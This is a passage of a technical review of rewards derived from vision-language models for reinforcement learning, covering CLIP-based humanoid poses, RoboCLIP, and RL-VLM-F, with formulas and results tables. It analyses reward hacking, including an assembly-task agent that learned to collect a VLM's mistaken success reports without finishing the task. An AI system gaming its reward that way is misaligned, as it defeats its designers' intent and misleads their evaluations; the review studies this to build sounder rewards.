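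This tests the CLIP reward under optimization. Choosing the policy by its CLIP reward involves no human judgement, and if training had found a way to exploit CLIP, the exploit would most likely show in the highest-scoring policy. Five of the eight poses passed.

The protocol is weak in other ways. The rater had a stake in the result, and Rocamonde and colleagues call the evaluation very basic and possibly biased, which is why they also published videos. All 100 episodes came from a single policy, so a score of 100 percent shows that this policy was consistent but not how many of the four training runs would have worked. A robot that knelt for half the episode and then fell over would also have passed.

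The rater's written criteria are the study's closest record of designer intent, and they include details that the text prompts omit. For kneeling, both knees had to touch the floor and the robot had to keep its balance. The prompt "a humanoid robot kneeling" mentions neither condition. The trained robot met both anyway, perhaps because pictures captioned "kneeling" usually show them. This is the best reason to hope that a foundation model can supply parts of the designer's intent that the prompt leaves out.

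The experiment shows that a sentence can be enough to specify a new pose, which is useful in itself. It doesn't show that the sentence did better than a hand-written reward would have, because nobody wrote one for kneeling or the lotus position. An engineer with access to the joint angles might have got the same poses, with more work.

The failures probably have different causes. The robot's feet are round, so standing on one leg may be physically impossible in the simulator, in which case we can't judge the reward from the zero. A robot with its arms crossed or its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP can't distinguish such poses. *FuRL* (2024) similarly concludes that rewards from pretrained VLMs capture the coarse meaning of a task but are inaccurate about some details. Regularization didn't fix the failure on any of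 the three poses. Agents did about as well with α = 0.2 as without regularization, and worse with larger values.

### Comparisons with hand-written rewards

Other researchers have since run some of the missing comparisons. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) tested standing with the largest CLIP model that Rocamonde and colleagues had used, but with a different humanoid and learning algorithm. Every agent was scored with a hand-written reward that depends on how straight the robot's spine is. Agents trained on that reward averaged 288 over five seeds, and agents trained on CLIP's reward averaged 247, or 86 percent as much. That is a good result for a reward based on images alone, since the scoring favored agents trained on the hand-written reward.

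They also asked 25 people, recruited online, whether a video of each trained robot matched its sentence. For the robots trained with CLIP, 64 percent accepted the splits, 52 percent the lotus position and 48 percent the kneeling. The earlier 100 percent is the share of episodes that one rater accepted, so it is not directly comparable. The margin between a pass and a fail is also small, since 52 percent is 13 people and 48 percent is 12. Even so, about half of the people recruited online rejected two poses that the original rater had passed every time. This may be because the robot and algorithm were different, or because the original rater was more lenient.

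In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of reward by adding a CLIP reward to the hand-written one on nine humanoid tasks and measuring the hand-written return. To save computation, they fitted a separate reward model to CLIP's scores instead of querying CLIP at every step. Adding the CLIP reward raised the return on some tasks that call for a fixed pose, from 577 to 729 for standing and from 257 to 654 for an easier balancing task, but lowered it from 648 to 15 for running.

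CLIP scores one image at a time, which explains the failure at running. The agent earns the most reward by holding the single pose that best matches "running", but real running requires it to keep changing pose. A model that processes video should have less trouble. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues used ViCLIP, a video version of CLIP, with a formula that lets the hand-written reward take over as behaviour improves, the return for running reached 749. In *ViSTa Dataset* (2024), David Lindner, who also worked on VLM-RM, tested models on more than 4,000 videos of tasks with several steps. CLIP and ViCLIP both recognized objects well, but even ViCLIP failed to judge whether the steps had happened in sequence. Only GPT-4o, a generative model from OpenAI, did better than trivially.

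*MVR* also includes a sitting task in which it was the hand-written reward that missed the intent. That reward was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, including when it sat on the chair's leg, leaned against the chair or perched on the edge. The video-based reward gave these positions low scores, and adding it raised the return from 512 to 757. The evidence is limited because the three positions are examples picked from 20 episodes and no independent raters judged them. But the case is a direct example of what supporters of foundation-model rewards hope for, that the model can detect errors the code does not penalize.

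CLIP rewards do much worse with robot arms. In *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026), CLIP rewards averaged 4.8 percent success on seven tasks, while hand-written dense rewards averaged 99.3 percent.

### Changing the picture

The humanoid results also depended on how the simulator rendered the scene. With the original graphics and camera, the kneeling agent succeeded in 36 percent of episodes. More realistic colours for the robot and the background raised this to 91 percent, and also using a fixed camera, angled slightly downwards, raised it to 100 percent. The original camera moved with the robot, which made some poses impossible to judge.

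None of these changes altered the sentence, the robot's body or what the designer wanted. A hand-written reward computed from joint positions would have been the same in all three versions. With CLIP, part of designing the reward is adjusting the image, and a designer may not know that the image needs adjusting until an agent has failed. On a real robot, the designer can move the camera but has much less control over the rest of the scene. Real scenes look more like the photographs CLIP learned from, though, so they may need less adjustment.

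### Why a smooth improvement produced a sudden jump

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling experiment with four CLIP models of different sizes, using two seeds for each. The success rate was 0 percent with the three smaller models (RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14) and 100 percent with the largest, ViT-bigG-14.

They also measured how well each model's reward agreed with human labels, using EPIC distance. The full definition first adjusts each reward function to remove the effects of potential-based shaping, but for a pose the calculation is simple. Label each image 1 if it shows the pose and 0 if it doesn't, and let ρ be the correlation between these labels and CLIP's rewards. Then

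EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for perfect agreement, about 0.71 when the two are unrelated and 1 when they are exactly opposed. The correlation itself depends on how far apart the average scores are:

ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (average reward on pose images − average reward on the rest) / σ

Here p is the share of images that show the pose, and σ is the standard deviation of CLIP's rewards over all the images. Suppose half of the images show kneeling, σ is 0.04, and kneeling images score 0.04 higher on average than the others. Then ρ is 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. If kneeling images score 0.06 higher instead, with the same σ, ρ rises to 0.75 and the distance falls to 0.35.

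The distance fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size, but the success rate didn't improve until the last increase in size. Rocamonde and colleagues say that the point at which an agent will start to succeed is hard to predict, and that this is common with large models.

A likely reason is that EPIC distance depends on averages, while training maximizes reward. Imagine that kneeling images score 0.30, most other images score 0.26, and one awkward crouch scores 0.31. The crouch hardly affects the correlation, but a policy that finds it will hold it for the whole episode, and the rater will record a failure every time. If a better model raises kneeling to 0.32, the correlation improves only a little, but the best policy changes from crouching to kneeling. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) offers some support. In its experiments, rewarding behaviour that hadn't followed the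 instruction slowed learning more than failing to reward behaviour that had followed it.

The choice of images may also have hidden the problem. Rocamonde and colleagues took them from the training run that earned the highest reward with the largest model. If a smaller model gave a high score to a strange pose that never occurred in that run, the labelled images would not reveal the error.

### Many goals with one CLIP reward

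At about the same time, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried CLIP rewards on a much wider range of goals. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023), they trained agents to carry out goals given in words. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent has to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In AndroidEnv, a simulated phone, it has to open a named app, either from a set of ten common apps or from a larger set that adds fifty less familiar ones.

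Their reward is closer to a success signal than to VLM-RM's continuous score. Like MineCLIP's, it starts from the probability that the image belongs with the sentence for the current goal and not with those for other goals:

P(goal) = exp(c_goal / τ) / Σ exp(c_i / τ)

Each c is a cosine similarity, the sum runs over all the sentences, and the temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity affect P. The reward is 1 if P exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise, and a reward of 1 ends the episode. Suppose there are two sentences, τ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.9. Similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 give a P of 0.99 and a reward of 1, while similarities of 0.28 and 0.27 give a P of 0.73 and a reward of 0.

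The agents trained only on this reward. Baumli and colleagues also recorded the simulator's true reward, which rose with CLIP's in both environments, including on goals kept out of training. The true reward stayed below CLIP's because CLIP sometimes rewarded the agent for goals it hadn't reached. The researchers saw no reward hacking within their training budget, meaning that the true reward never dropped while CLIP's kept rising. Like the CartPole test, this experiment measures CLIP only against a hand-written reward.

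The wording of the sentence made a large difference on the phone tasks. More descriptive templates, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than the command "Open [TASK]". Baumli and colleagues suggest this is because CLIP learned from captions, which describe pictures and rarely give orders. Both phrasings express the same intent, so the designer has to know something about CLIP's training data to choose the better one.

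### Do larger models give better rewards?

Baumli and colleagues also found a benefit from scale when they compared models from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters on a fixed set of Playhouse recordings. The larger models had higher precision (the share of rewards that were deserved) and recall (the share of real successes that earned a reward). Agents trained with the larger models also earned more true reward on the held-out goals. These results support the scaling claim more strongly than the kneeling test does, because they cover many goals and the agents improved along with the reward.

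Later work only partly confirms the trend. *VLM-RL* (2024), a study of simulated driving, tests the three largest models from the kneeling experiment and a smaller one. During a collision, the smallest model's reward stayed nearly flat at about −0.02, while the largest model's fell to −0.14. But the trained drivers didn't improve steadily with model size. The second-largest model produced the fewest collisions, mainly because its car drove at only about 2 km/h. The third-largest produced the fastest car and the most collisions. The largest gave the best balance between speed and safety, although the smallest matched it in distance and routes completed. *VLM-RL* combines CLIP's score with hand-written information about the vehicle's state, which may have made the effect of model size harder to see.

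In *MVR*, a ViCLIP model with 428 million parameters scored higher than one with 150 million on three of four tasks, though one of the three was effectively a tie (918.6 to 918.0). The smaller model won the fourth. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that return fell from 31.8 to 16.1 on another driving task after a switch to a larger CLIP model. That return includes the CLIP-based reward, so changing the model also changed part of the measure. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) gives the same results and suggests that the sentences and settings, chosen for the smaller model, may not have suited the larger one.

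The trend does appear outside agent training. In *PromptEcho* (2026), which uses VLM rewards to train image generators, a model with 32 billion parameters produced an improvement of 26.8 percentage points on the main comparison, compared with 18.3 for one with 8 billion. But Lee and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on robot videos, scored robot behaviour more accurately than much larger general-purpose models.

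Larger models usually separate success from failure more accurately and often produce better agents, but not reliably enough for a designer to choose a reward model by size alone. Rocamonde and colleagues predicted that future models would overcome most of CLIP's limitations. This looks reasonable for recognizing poses, but it is less convincing for faults that appear only when an agent starts to exploit the reward.

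### Optimization pressure

Rocamonde and colleagues describe VLM-RM as remarkably robust when the model is large enough, but they leave the question of how robust these rewards are under optimization pressure to future work. Their experiments give only a partial answer. Ten million steps of training led to five correct poses, according to one rater. They didn't track human ratings during training to see whether behaviour got worse as CLIP's reward kept rising. Baumli and colleagues limit their finding to the training budget they used.

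Later results show that the concern was justified. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* describes an agent trained on a robot assembly task with yes-or-no rewards from a generative VLM. The VLM often reported success before the task was complete. The agent learned to collect these mistaken rewards and never finished the task.

Rocamonde and colleagues expect some problems to remain even with much better models. A sentence may leave out part of what the designer wants, especially when the task is complex. A model that understands "clean the kitchen" perfectly still can't know which items the owner wants to keep. For complex tasks, they suggest specifying the reward in several steps, for example with a model that can discuss the task with the user. They also consider it crucial to monitor trained agents independently of the reward model. In their own study, one author did this by watching videos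 of the agents.

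## RoboCLIP: robot rewards from one video or one sentence

A video model can score motion, which CLIP couldn't do for the running humanoid. It can also compare the agent's attempt with a recording of someone else doing the task. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried both uses on simulated robot arms in *RoboCLIP*. The designer supplies one sentence or one demonstration video, and a pretrained video-language model turns it into a reward.

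### One score for a whole episode

Despite its name, RoboCLIP uses a model called S3D rather than CLIP. S3D was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people doing everyday activities, paired with descriptions. The clips contain no robot manipulation. S3D encodes video and text as vectors in one space, as CLIP does with images and text.

An episode lasts 128 steps. The software stores the camera image from each step, cuts the sequence to 32 frames (the length S3D was trained on) and crops each frame to its centre. S3D encodes the result as a vector z_v. It also encodes the designer's sentence or demonstration, as z_d. The reward is then

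r = z_d · z_v at the last step, and 0 at every earlier step

The reward is a dot product rather than a cosine, so when two videos' vectors are at the same acute angle to z_d, the video with the longer vector gets a higher reward. The agent receives a single number for 128 actions, so the reward is as sparse as a success signal. Unlike a success signal, though, it can be higher for a failed attempt that looks somewhat like the task than for one that looks nothing like it.

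Sontakke and colleagues first tested S3D's scores on fixed behaviour in Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They recorded ten videos per task, with the robot performing better in some than in others, and correlated S3D's scores with the task's hand-written reward. For each task, the correlation was highest when S3D was given the sentence describing that task. This is encouraging for a model that never learned from robots, but ten videos per task is a small sample, and the right sentence could outperform the others without producing accurate scores.

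RoboCLIP also tried CLIP in S3D's place, giving it the last image of the episode and a sentence. CLIP provided no useful signal, which the paper attributes to the lack of information about motion. A picture of a half-open drawer can't show whether the robot is opening or closing it. However, the S3D agents in the same test learned from demonstration videos and the CLIP agent from a sentence, so some of the gap may come from that difference.

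### Two to three times better than what?

In the main result, RoboCLIP's agents did two to three times better than GAIL and AIRL "zero-shot", meaning before any further training on the task's own reward. GAIL and AIRL learn a reward from demonstrations. Each trains a second network to distinguish the demonstrator's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent when that network classifies its behaviour as the demonstrator's. Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that both methods normally need many demonstrations, and here they had only one. However, that demonstration recorded exact simulator states, which gave GAIL and AIRL an advantage over RoboCLIP, whose reward used only images.

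This is good evidence that a pretrained video model helps when demonstrations are scarce. But neither baseline is a hand-written reward, so the result doesn't show how RoboCLIP compares with those.

The size of the improvement is also hard to interpret, because the charts show hand-written reward per episode, not the share of episodes that succeeded. An agent that hovers near a button may earn twice as much as one that stays further away, though neither presses it. The scale is arbitrary too. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the benchmark's dense rewards began as one pick-and-place function, modified for each new task, and a second set later replaced them. At success, the pick-and-place reward reached about 1,200 per step in the old version and 10 in the new one.

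As with CLIP and the phone screenshots, the designer had to describe what the task looked like rather than its purpose. For closing a door, the sentence was "robot closing black box", presumably because the simulated door looks like a black box. On harder tasks, including pushing a coffee cup and opening a tap, the agents sometimes approached the object without completing the task. Training them further on one demonstration that included the robot's actions raised their rewards by about 200 percent.

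### Where the dense reward appears

Two of the charts do include a hand-written dense reward. One covers Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen where the arm's tasks are to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged one. S3D matches sentences poorly to this kitchen's graphics, so RoboCLIP used one demonstration video per task, recorded in the same simulator. Sontakke and colleagues don't give numerical values for the bars, but they report that RoboCLIP's agents solved the tasks, while the baselines performed poorly and generally didn't touch the objects.

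The hand-written kitchen reward increases as the object nears its goal but does not depend on the gripper's position, so an untrained agent that moves its arm without touching the object learns nothing from it. The Minecraft reward for milking a cow avoided this problem by increasing as the agent approached the cow. A similar term for reaching the kettle would have made the baseline much stronger.

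The dense reward was also the measure for comparing all the agents. If an agent trained on another reward scores higher on this measure than an agent trained directly on the dense reward, the direct training must have failed to find behaviour that would have scored well. RoboCLIP's advantage in the kitchen is therefore that its reward is easier to learn from, not that it expresses the designer's intent better.

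The other chart covers three Meta-World tasks in which RoboCLIP learned from videos made outside Meta-World: animations of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone recording of a person opening a fridge. The chart also includes dense-reward agents, but the discussion compares RoboCLIP only with GAIL and AIRL.

Sontakke and colleagues make one more claim against the dense reward, in an experiment on closing a drawer. They had a video of a robot pressing a button and edited its vector by arithmetic:

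z_edited = z(button video) − z("red button") + z("green drawer")

The RoboCLIP paper reports that the edited vector trained a better policy than the dense reward did, but the accompanying chart has bars only for three versions of RoboCLIP and none for the dense reward.

### The wrist twirl

In the demonstration for the hinged cabinet, the arm twirled its wrist as it opened the door. The trained policy also twirled its wrist and missed the handle, but the motion pushed the door near the hinge and opened it anyway. In the demonstration for the sliding cabinet, the demonstrator's arm swung in a wide arc. The policy copied the arc, missed the cabinet on its first swipe, then adjusted and caught the handle.

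Whether the hinge policy did what the designer wanted depends on the purpose of the demonstration. If the designer only wanted the door open, the policy succeeded. If the designer wanted the robot to use the handle, perhaps because pushing near a hinge strains it, the policy failed. If the twirl was part of the request, the policy copied the style but made contact in the wrong place. The video fits all three readings because it shows the door opening, the gripper using the handle and the wrist twirling.

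The reward also doesn't separate what the designer wants from incidental features of the demonstration. Suppose, for simplicity, that S3D's vectors had one coordinate for "the door ends up open" and one for "the wrist twirls", and that the demonstration's vector is (0.8, 0.6). An agent that opens the door without a twirl produces (1, 0) and gets a reward of 0.8. An agent that twirls beside a closed door produces (0, 1) and gets 0.6. An agent that does both in the demonstrator's proportions gets 1. A designer who cares only about the door would want the first and third agents to get the same reward and the second to get nothing. The real vectors have no such labelled coordinates, but any reward for overall resemblance will also reward incidental features that the model encodes.

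Sontakke and colleagues present the copied twirl as a strength because it suggests that S3D encodes motion even when it can't interpret the scene. That would be a strength for teaching a dance, but for opening cabinets the twirl looks more like incidental style. The policy reproduced the most conspicuous movement and missed the contact that made the movement useful. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, saw the same pattern with ORCA, a different video-based reward. When their agents failed, they followed the general motion of the demonstration but missed details such as lining up the gripper with the object.

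A reward from one video can also lead an agent to skip an essential part of the demonstration, the opposite of the cabinet policy's mistake of keeping a flourish that was probably unnecessary. ORCA estimates the probability that the agent has matched the demonstration's frames in order. In one of Huey and colleagues' tasks, the point is to pick up a stick and use it to push a water bottle. One version of their agent ignored the stick and went straight for the bottle. The arm started near the stick, so the agent probably got partial credit for the early frames without grasping anything.

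The obvious remedy is to show more demonstrations. If one person twirls and another doesn't, but the door opens both times, the twirl is probably optional. RoboCLIP can't make that inference. When Sontakke and colleagues used two or four demonstrations, the agents did worse than with one. A likely reason, which they suggest, is that adding up dot products amounts to blending the demonstrations:

z₁ · z_v + z₂ · z_v = (z₁ + z₂) · z_v

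The agent is rewarded for resembling the sum of the two vectors, which may not resemble any successful attempt. A method that learned what the demonstrations have in common could use the extra videos to narrow down the designer's intent. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) makes the related criticism that a reward tied to demonstrations favours one solution and is undefined in states the demonstrations never reach.

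### Choosing a policy by the true reward

RoboCLIP has no rule for when to stop training. Sontakke and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps and kept the policy that scored best on the true, hand-written task reward. They list this as a limitation, since no such reward exists on a real robot and a person would have to monitor progress.

Selecting policies by the true reward seriously weakens any claim that RoboCLIP can replace hand-written rewards. For example, five policies saved during training might have steadily rising video scores but open the door in 10, 50, 80, 30 and 0 percent of episodes, because the agent starts to exploit the video model after the third. Selecting by the true reward would keep the third policy and report 80 percent, while selecting by the video score would keep the fifth, which never opens the door. The published result would be the same whether or not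 the later policies had collapsed, so it doesn't show whether the video score remains reliable under optimization. Rocamonde and colleagues avoided this problem by using CLIP's own reward to choose their humanoid policies.

RoboCLIP still saves some work because it scores every training episode. To select a policy, a person would only have to check each saved one, which they could do by watching a few videos. But their judgement would then be part of the method and should be counted in the work it requires.

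### Later comparisons with hand-written rewards

RoboCLIP has become a common baseline and often performs poorly. Huey and colleagues gave it demonstrations in which most of the motion was sped up five to ten times, and it failed on all ten Meta-World tasks. It also did badly in the RL-VLM-F experiments, where it was given only a sentence.

*MVR* (Luo and colleagues) rebuilt RoboCLIP on the newer video model ViCLIP and added its reward to the hand-written one. On nine humanoid tasks, the mean return was almost the same with RoboCLIP (469) as without it (468). Standing improved from 577 to 850 and walking from 511 to 737, but an easy sitting task fell from 822 to 554 and running from 648 to 501. On ten Meta-World tasks, average success rose from 44 to 51 percent. That gain could easily be chance, because each task had only five seeds and differences on single tasks ranged from 40 points worse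 to 50 points better.

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, offer a more direct comparison. Their reward model starts from CLIP's encoders, and they trained it further on robot videos, an approach that RoboReward later took up. It scores the video so far at every step, and its training includes a penalty whenever the score S drops during a successful demonstration:

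penalty = max(S_t − S_{t+1}, 0)

Scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 would incur a penalty of 0.1 for the drop from 0.5 to 0.4. The model therefore learns to give a reward that rises with progress, which neither CLIP nor S3D was trained to do. The agent also receives the hand-written success signal, with a weight of 50 against 1 for the model's score, so that completing the task outweighs that score.

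Alakuijala and colleagues used 25 Meta-World tasks on which an agent trained with the hand-written dense reward reaches at least 98 percent success. For each task, they measured the other agents after as much training as this agent needed to reach that level. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Tasks | Hand-written dense reward | Critic trained on Meta-World, plus success signal | Critic trained on real robots, plus success signal | Success signal only |
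|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 easier | at least 98 | 65 | 54 | 53 |
| 13 harder | at least 98 | 91 | 72 | 62 |
| All 25 | at least 98 | 78 | 63 | 58 |

Agents clearly learn fastest with the hand-written reward. The critic trained on Meta-World comes close on the harder tasks, where agents had more time to learn, but its training data included 40 successful videos of every task. The other critic was trained on 698,000 episodes recorded with real robots in various laboratories. It beat the success signal alone by five points, with a standard error of about four on each score.

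On six tasks left out of the critic's training, the success rate was 72 percent with the critic, about 50 percent with RoboCLIP fine-tuned on the same videos, and 41 percent with the success signal alone. The critic was also better at recognizing success. When choosing the one successful attempt out of six on unfamiliar tasks, it was right 80 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for RoboCLIP and 17 percent for random guessing.

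Alakuijala and colleagues dropped every task that the hand-written reward couldn't reliably solve, which favours that reward because a learned reward has the most to add on those tasks. *Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports large gains on three Meta-World tasks where the dense reward worked badly. Its agents learn from videos that a generative model produces from a prompt. They earned higher returns than an agent trained on the dense reward: 582 against 193 for picking an object out of a hole, 822 against 398 for picking from a bin, and 814 against 154 for placing an object on a shelf. As in the kitchen, these are gains in the benchmark's own reward, so they show only that the videos helped the agents learn.

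## RL-VLM-F: rewards learned from a model's preferences between images

*RL-VLM-F*, by Yufei Wang, Zhanyi Sun and colleagues, includes a robot-arm experiment that gives more direct evidence that a foundation model's reward can fit a task better than a hand-written one. Their method, also called RL-VLM-F, learns a reward from a generative VLM's preferences between pairs of images.

### The training loop

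The designer supplies one description of the goal, such as "to open the drawer". Training then repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in the simulator, and the software stores an image of each state it reaches.
2. At regular intervals, the software draws random pairs of images from the store and sends them to the VLM along with the goal.
3. The VLM compares the images in writing, and a second prompt turns the comparison into a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if the text is unsure or finds no difference. The software discards pairs labelled −1.
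4. The remaining labels train a reward model, a small neural network that gives each image a number.
5. The software recalculates the reward for all stored experience with the updated model, and the policy continues training.

On the robot-arm tasks, the VLM compared 40 pairs of images every 4,000 steps, up to a total of 20,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues prompted it first for an analysis of each pair and then for a label. When they asked for both in a single prompt, success was lower on three of the four tasks they checked.

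RL-VLM-F updates its reward during training, which gives it some protection against reward hacking that a fixed CLIP reward lacks. A policy that finds a pose CLIP overrates can keep exploiting it. In RL-VLM-F, images of the new behaviour enter the store, and if the VLM ranks them below images of real progress, the next update lowers their reward. This only corrects errors in the learned reward model. If the VLM itself ranks the wrong image higher, more queries will reinforce the mistake.

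### From preferences to a reward

The formula that Nait El Barj and Sautory use for preferences between trajectories in a maze is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. RL-VLM-F applies it to single images. For images A and B with rewards r_A and r_B, it simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training reduces the loss −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model assigned to the image the VLM preferred. P depends only on the difference between the two images' rewards.

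Suppose image A shows a cube 5 cm from a hole and image B shows it 20 cm away, but an untrained reward model gives A a reward of 0.2 and B a reward of 0.5. The model's predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.43. If the VLM prefers A, the loss is 0.85, and training raises A's reward and lowers B's. Once the rewards reach 0.6 and −0.2, the probability is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37.

The formula also shows how much error the method can tolerate. If the VLM picks A in 80 percent of comparisons like this one, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At 60 percent, the difference shrinks to 0.41, but A still ranks higher. At 40 percent, it becomes −0.41 and the reward favours the wrong image. Scattered errors therefore weaken the reward, but it reverses when the VLM consistently favours a particular wrong state.

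### Results on seven tasks

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, with five seeds each. One was CartPole. Three used the Meta-World robot arm to open a drawer, push a soccer ball into a goal, and sweep a green cube into a hole. The other three came from SoftGym, a set of tasks with soft materials and liquids: folding a cloth diagonally, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it.

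Four other methods also used only a sentence and images. One had the VLM score single images from 0 to 1. Two scored the similarity between image and sentence, one with CLIP and the other with BLIP-2, another vision-language model. The fourth was RoboCLIP, given a sentence instead of a video and run only on the Meta-World tasks. RL-VLM-F did best on all seven tasks, and the CLIP and BLIP-2 rewards solved only CartPole.

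The raw VLM score failed on the drawer task. Its reward stayed at zero throughout, probably because the VLM gave most training images a 0 and the reward model learned to always predict 0. Comparing two images can still help in that case, because a drawer open by a centimetre is better than a closed one even if both would score 0.

Wang and colleagues also ran the same loop with the benchmark's hand-written reward in place of the VLM, labeling the image with the higher reward in each pair as the better one. They expected these "ground-truth preferences" to set an upper limit on performance. RL-VLM-F matched them on five tasks, did worse on cloth folding, and did better on sweeping the cube.

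RL-VLM-F scores the Meta-World tasks with the benchmark's success check. It scores the other four by return under the same hand-written reward that supplied the ground-truth preferences, so results on those four can't show whether a learned reward matches the designer's intent better than the hand-written one.

The close match with ground-truth preferences may not hold in general. *VARP* (2025) found that policies trained on ordinary VLM preferences in Meta-World did worse than those trained on ground-truth preferences. It narrowed the gap by adding sketches to the VLM's input and by taking the agent's own preferences into account.

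### Sweep Into

In the Sweep Into task, the arm has to push the cube across a table into a square hole. Agents succeeded more often when the labels for the pairs came from the VLM than when they came from the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the hand-written reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which isn't needed to push it. The VLM's goal was only "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole". They suggest the learned reward may therefore reflect the true task better.

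Such a term could mislead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the code gives up to 10 points for having the cube near the hole and 5 for holding it. An image of the gripper holding the cube far from the hole might earn 7 points, 2 for position and 5 for holding, while an image of a loose cube close to the hole might earn 6. The code would label the first image as better, but a VLM following the task description should choose the second. Enough pairs labeled this way by the code would train the reward model to score grasping highly.

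The explanation is plausible because Meta-World's dense rewards began as a reward function for pick-and-place, a task that requires grasping. The Farama Foundation's documentation page for the benchmark, *Reward Functions*, describes the rewards as well shaped and the tasks as solvable by current algorithms. These claims concern how well algorithms can learn from the rewards, not whether the rewards capture the designer's intent.

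Still, this is a conjecture about one task, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeating the experiment without the grasping term. They could test it by labeling pairs by the distance between the cube and the hole, which they already used to measure progress. If those labels did as well as the VLM's, the problem would be one unnecessary term in the reward function. The designer could simply delete it, since the sentence given to the VLM already reads like a description of the corrected reward.

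Another possible cause is that Wang and colleagues made the robot invisible in the Meta-World images. Their description suggests that the reward model trained on hand-written labels also used these images. If so, it had to predict labels that depended partly on the gripper from images that didn't show it, and the grasping term would have acted as noise. The VLM labelled the same edited images, so its labels could not depend on anything missing from the reward model's input.

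Turning a reward into preferences also discards the size of the differences between rewards. Rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for three images produce the same labels as rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so a large bonus for finishing the task disappears. The main comparison therefore didn't test the hand-written reward as designers normally use it. In an additional experiment, Wang and colleagues trained policies directly on the hand-written reward, and they report that RL-VLM-F reached similar final performance on most tasks.

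Chen and colleagues report that agents trained directly on Sweep Into succeeded in every test episode, whether they were trained with the hand-written dense reward, the success signal alone, or RL-VLM-F. The comparison used only three seeds, with five episodes for the best saved policy from each, so it can't reveal differences in speed or reliability. But it shows that the dense reward, including any grasping term, didn't prevent agents from learning the task.

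The learned reward was also flawed on Sweep Into. Wang and colleagues plotted it along a successful demonstration of each of the three Meta-World tasks. For the drawer and the soccer ball, the reward was highest when the task had progressed furthest, but for Sweep Into it was not. The VLM's labels still produced better policies than labels from one hand-written function, even though the learned reward didn't follow the goal precisely.

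### Help with the images

Wang and colleagues made the Meta-World tasks easier for the VLM to judge. They adjusted the camera to put the object near the centre of the image and started the gripper close to it. They also erased the robot from the images so that the VLM would focus on the object. Erasing the robot is easy in a simulator but would require image-editing software with a real one.

Erasing the robot from the images also prevents the reward model from penalizing the arm's behavior, such as swinging wildly or hitting the table. This is acceptable if the designer cares only about the object, but then the designer has conveyed part of the intent by editing the images.

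Google's Gemini Pro provided the labels for six tasks. It did poorly on cloth folding, so Wang and colleagues switched to OpenAI's GPT-4V for that task, where usage quotas limited them to 500 labels. The policies received exact positions from the simulator instead of images, so the experiment tested whether a VLM could supply the reward but didn't test whether a robot could do the whole task by sight.

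These choices also mattered in later work. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which has VLMs rank several images at once, needed multiple trials and camera settings to find tasks that worked. Its VLMs struggled most with grasping. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a small open model, no policy succeeded even at reaching for a target.

### How accurate are the labels?

Wang and colleagues checked the VLM's labels against the hand-written reward. The VLM gave more correct than incorrect labels on every task, and it was generally more accurate when the two images differed more in task progress. *SPEAR* (2026) builds on this pattern by predicting which pairs a VLM can tell apart and querying only those that are also informative.

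For Sweep Into, this measure conflicts with the proposed explanation. If the hand-written reward wrongly prefers images with a grasped cube, the accuracy figure counts the VLM's correct disagreements as errors. People would have to label the same pairs to find out whether the VLM or the hand-written reward was right.

Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of VLM. On 100 pairs from Sweep Into, Chen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly 87 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a small Qwen model. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, found a strong order bias in Ovis2, an open model with 16 billion parameters. On four Meta-World tasks, it chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time. Because they tested every pair in both orders, this bias kept the model's accuracy between 48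 and 59 percent.

Müller and Kudenko then trained agents on the RL-VLM-F reward together with a success signal. The table shows label accuracy and how adding the RL-VLM-F reward affected learning, compared with using the success signal alone. The kitchen tasks (the first three rows) used a small Qwen model.

| Task | Label accuracy | Effect of adding the RL-VLM-F reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a microwave | 75% | Helped |
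| Turning on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning |
| Switching on a light | 60% | Interfered with learning |
| Pressing a button | 59% | Interfered with learning |
| Opening a window | 55% | Helped |

Average accuracy did not predict whether the reward would help. One likely reason is that the accuracy test used images from expert demonstrations, while the agents produced many images that an expert never would. The effect also depends on which states the errors favour, as the Bradley-Terry example suggests. A 70 percent accurate labeller whose mistakes all favour the same wrong state can do more damage than a 55 percent accurate one.

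### Keeping the success signal in charge

Müller and Kudenko propose using the VLM's preferences only for potential-based shaping, the form of reward that doesn't change which policy is best. They squash the learned reward r(s) to a value between 0 and 0.9 and use it as the potential Φ(s):

total reward = success signal + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

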